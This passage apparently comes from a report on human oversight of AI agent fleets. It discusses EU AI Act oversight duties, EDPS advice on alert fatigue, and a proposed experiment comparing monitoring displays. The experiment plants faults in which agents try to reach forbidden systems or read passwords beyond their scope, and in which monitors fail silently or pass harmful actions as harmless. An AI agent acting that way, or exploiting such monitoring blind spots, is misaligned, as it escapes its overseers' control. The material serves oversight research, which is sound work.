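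These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Article 14 requires neither a continuous display nor an alarm. An alarm-only console might satisfy the duty to monitor for anomalies if the alarms were good enough. It would be harder to defend if the monitoring could fail silently, because the overseer could not then detect anything. The safe stop is the most specific design requirement, and it implies that the provider has already worked out what a safe state is.

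The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses human oversight of automated decisions, such as those on welfare benefits, in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It advises designers to give operators enough time to react, to avoid excessive information, and to keep the language simple without oversimplifying. It also recommends that auditors check for alert fatigue and for operators who accept whatever the system recommends. In 95% of cases, Spanish police officers followed a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which may reflect a good system or uncritical officers.

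Several of the EDPS's suggestions would change the alert budget. It recommends having a second person check critical decisions. Doing this for every alert would double the review time. At the sensitive setting, the company would need about 84 reviewers, so it would have to limit second checks to the most serious alerts. Where a company can review only a sample, the EDPS recommends checking more of the high-risk or low-confidence cases, and warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened.

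The EDPS also cautions against assuming that explanations help. It cites a study of 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made them choose worse treatments. The EDPS concludes that no single model of oversight suits every system.

### An experiment to compare the designs

Existing tools for supervising fleets of agents have had little testing. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for observing and steering many long-running agents, but acknowledges that its user study was small and its participants were rather similar. It leaves experiments in which people steer several agents live to future work.

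A useful experiment would vary the overview and the alerts separately, which the hospital trial and the Iowa driving study did not do. Each participant would get an overview with graphs, alerts, both, or neither. Everyone could open the full logs, so researchers could use the group with neither to measure how well people do with information on demand alone. Automatic blocking would work the same way in all four groups, so that differences in blocking could not hide the effect of the displays.

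The participants should be people who already review agents' work. The experimenters would randomly assign them to conditions and have them supervise a simulated fleet for several weeks alongside other duties, because complacency takes time to develop and depends on having other tasks. The fleet would replay records of real agents' work in a closed environment, where a missed fault could do no harm.

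The planted faults should give each design a fair chance to fail:

- **A slow drift:** attempts to reach forbidden systems rise by 5% a day.
- **A sudden severe event:** an agent reads passwords outside its permitted scope.
- **A silent failure:** the monitor loses contact with 600 agents and raises no alert.
- **A miss by the monitor:** it rates a harmful action as harmless, and only the logs or the network's records show otherwise.
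- **A false lead:** an unusual burst of activity turns out to be legitimate.

The case that the monitor misses is probably the most informative, because it would show whether a reassuring overview makes people less likely to check for themselves. The false lead is necessary because without it, a group that stopped every agent would get a perfect score.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental workload and how well the system recovers. Experimenters should also record how much lead time remained when participants acted and how confident participants were that all was well. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that confidence cannot replace detection as a measure.

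If 60% of people with alerts alone detected a slow drift and the overview raised this to 75%, the experiment would need about 150 planted drifts in each condition, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of establishing the difference. Thirty people per condition could each review five drifts, though more people would be needed because one person's results are not independent. Five drifts in a few weeks is also far more than most reviewers would meet in practice, so everyone would probably do better than in ordinary work. Real threats are also rare in airport security, which inserts fictional ones into X-ray images at unpredictable times as a permanent part of the job, according to the EDPS. A company that did this with its agents could run the comparison for a year, with fewer faults a month.

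The results could change the allocation proposed here. If the overview did not help people notice slow drifts earlier, the graphs could move to a page that somebody opens once a day. If it helped with drifts but made people miss more of the harmful actions the monitor had passed as harmless, the company would have to decide which of the two was more important to catch.
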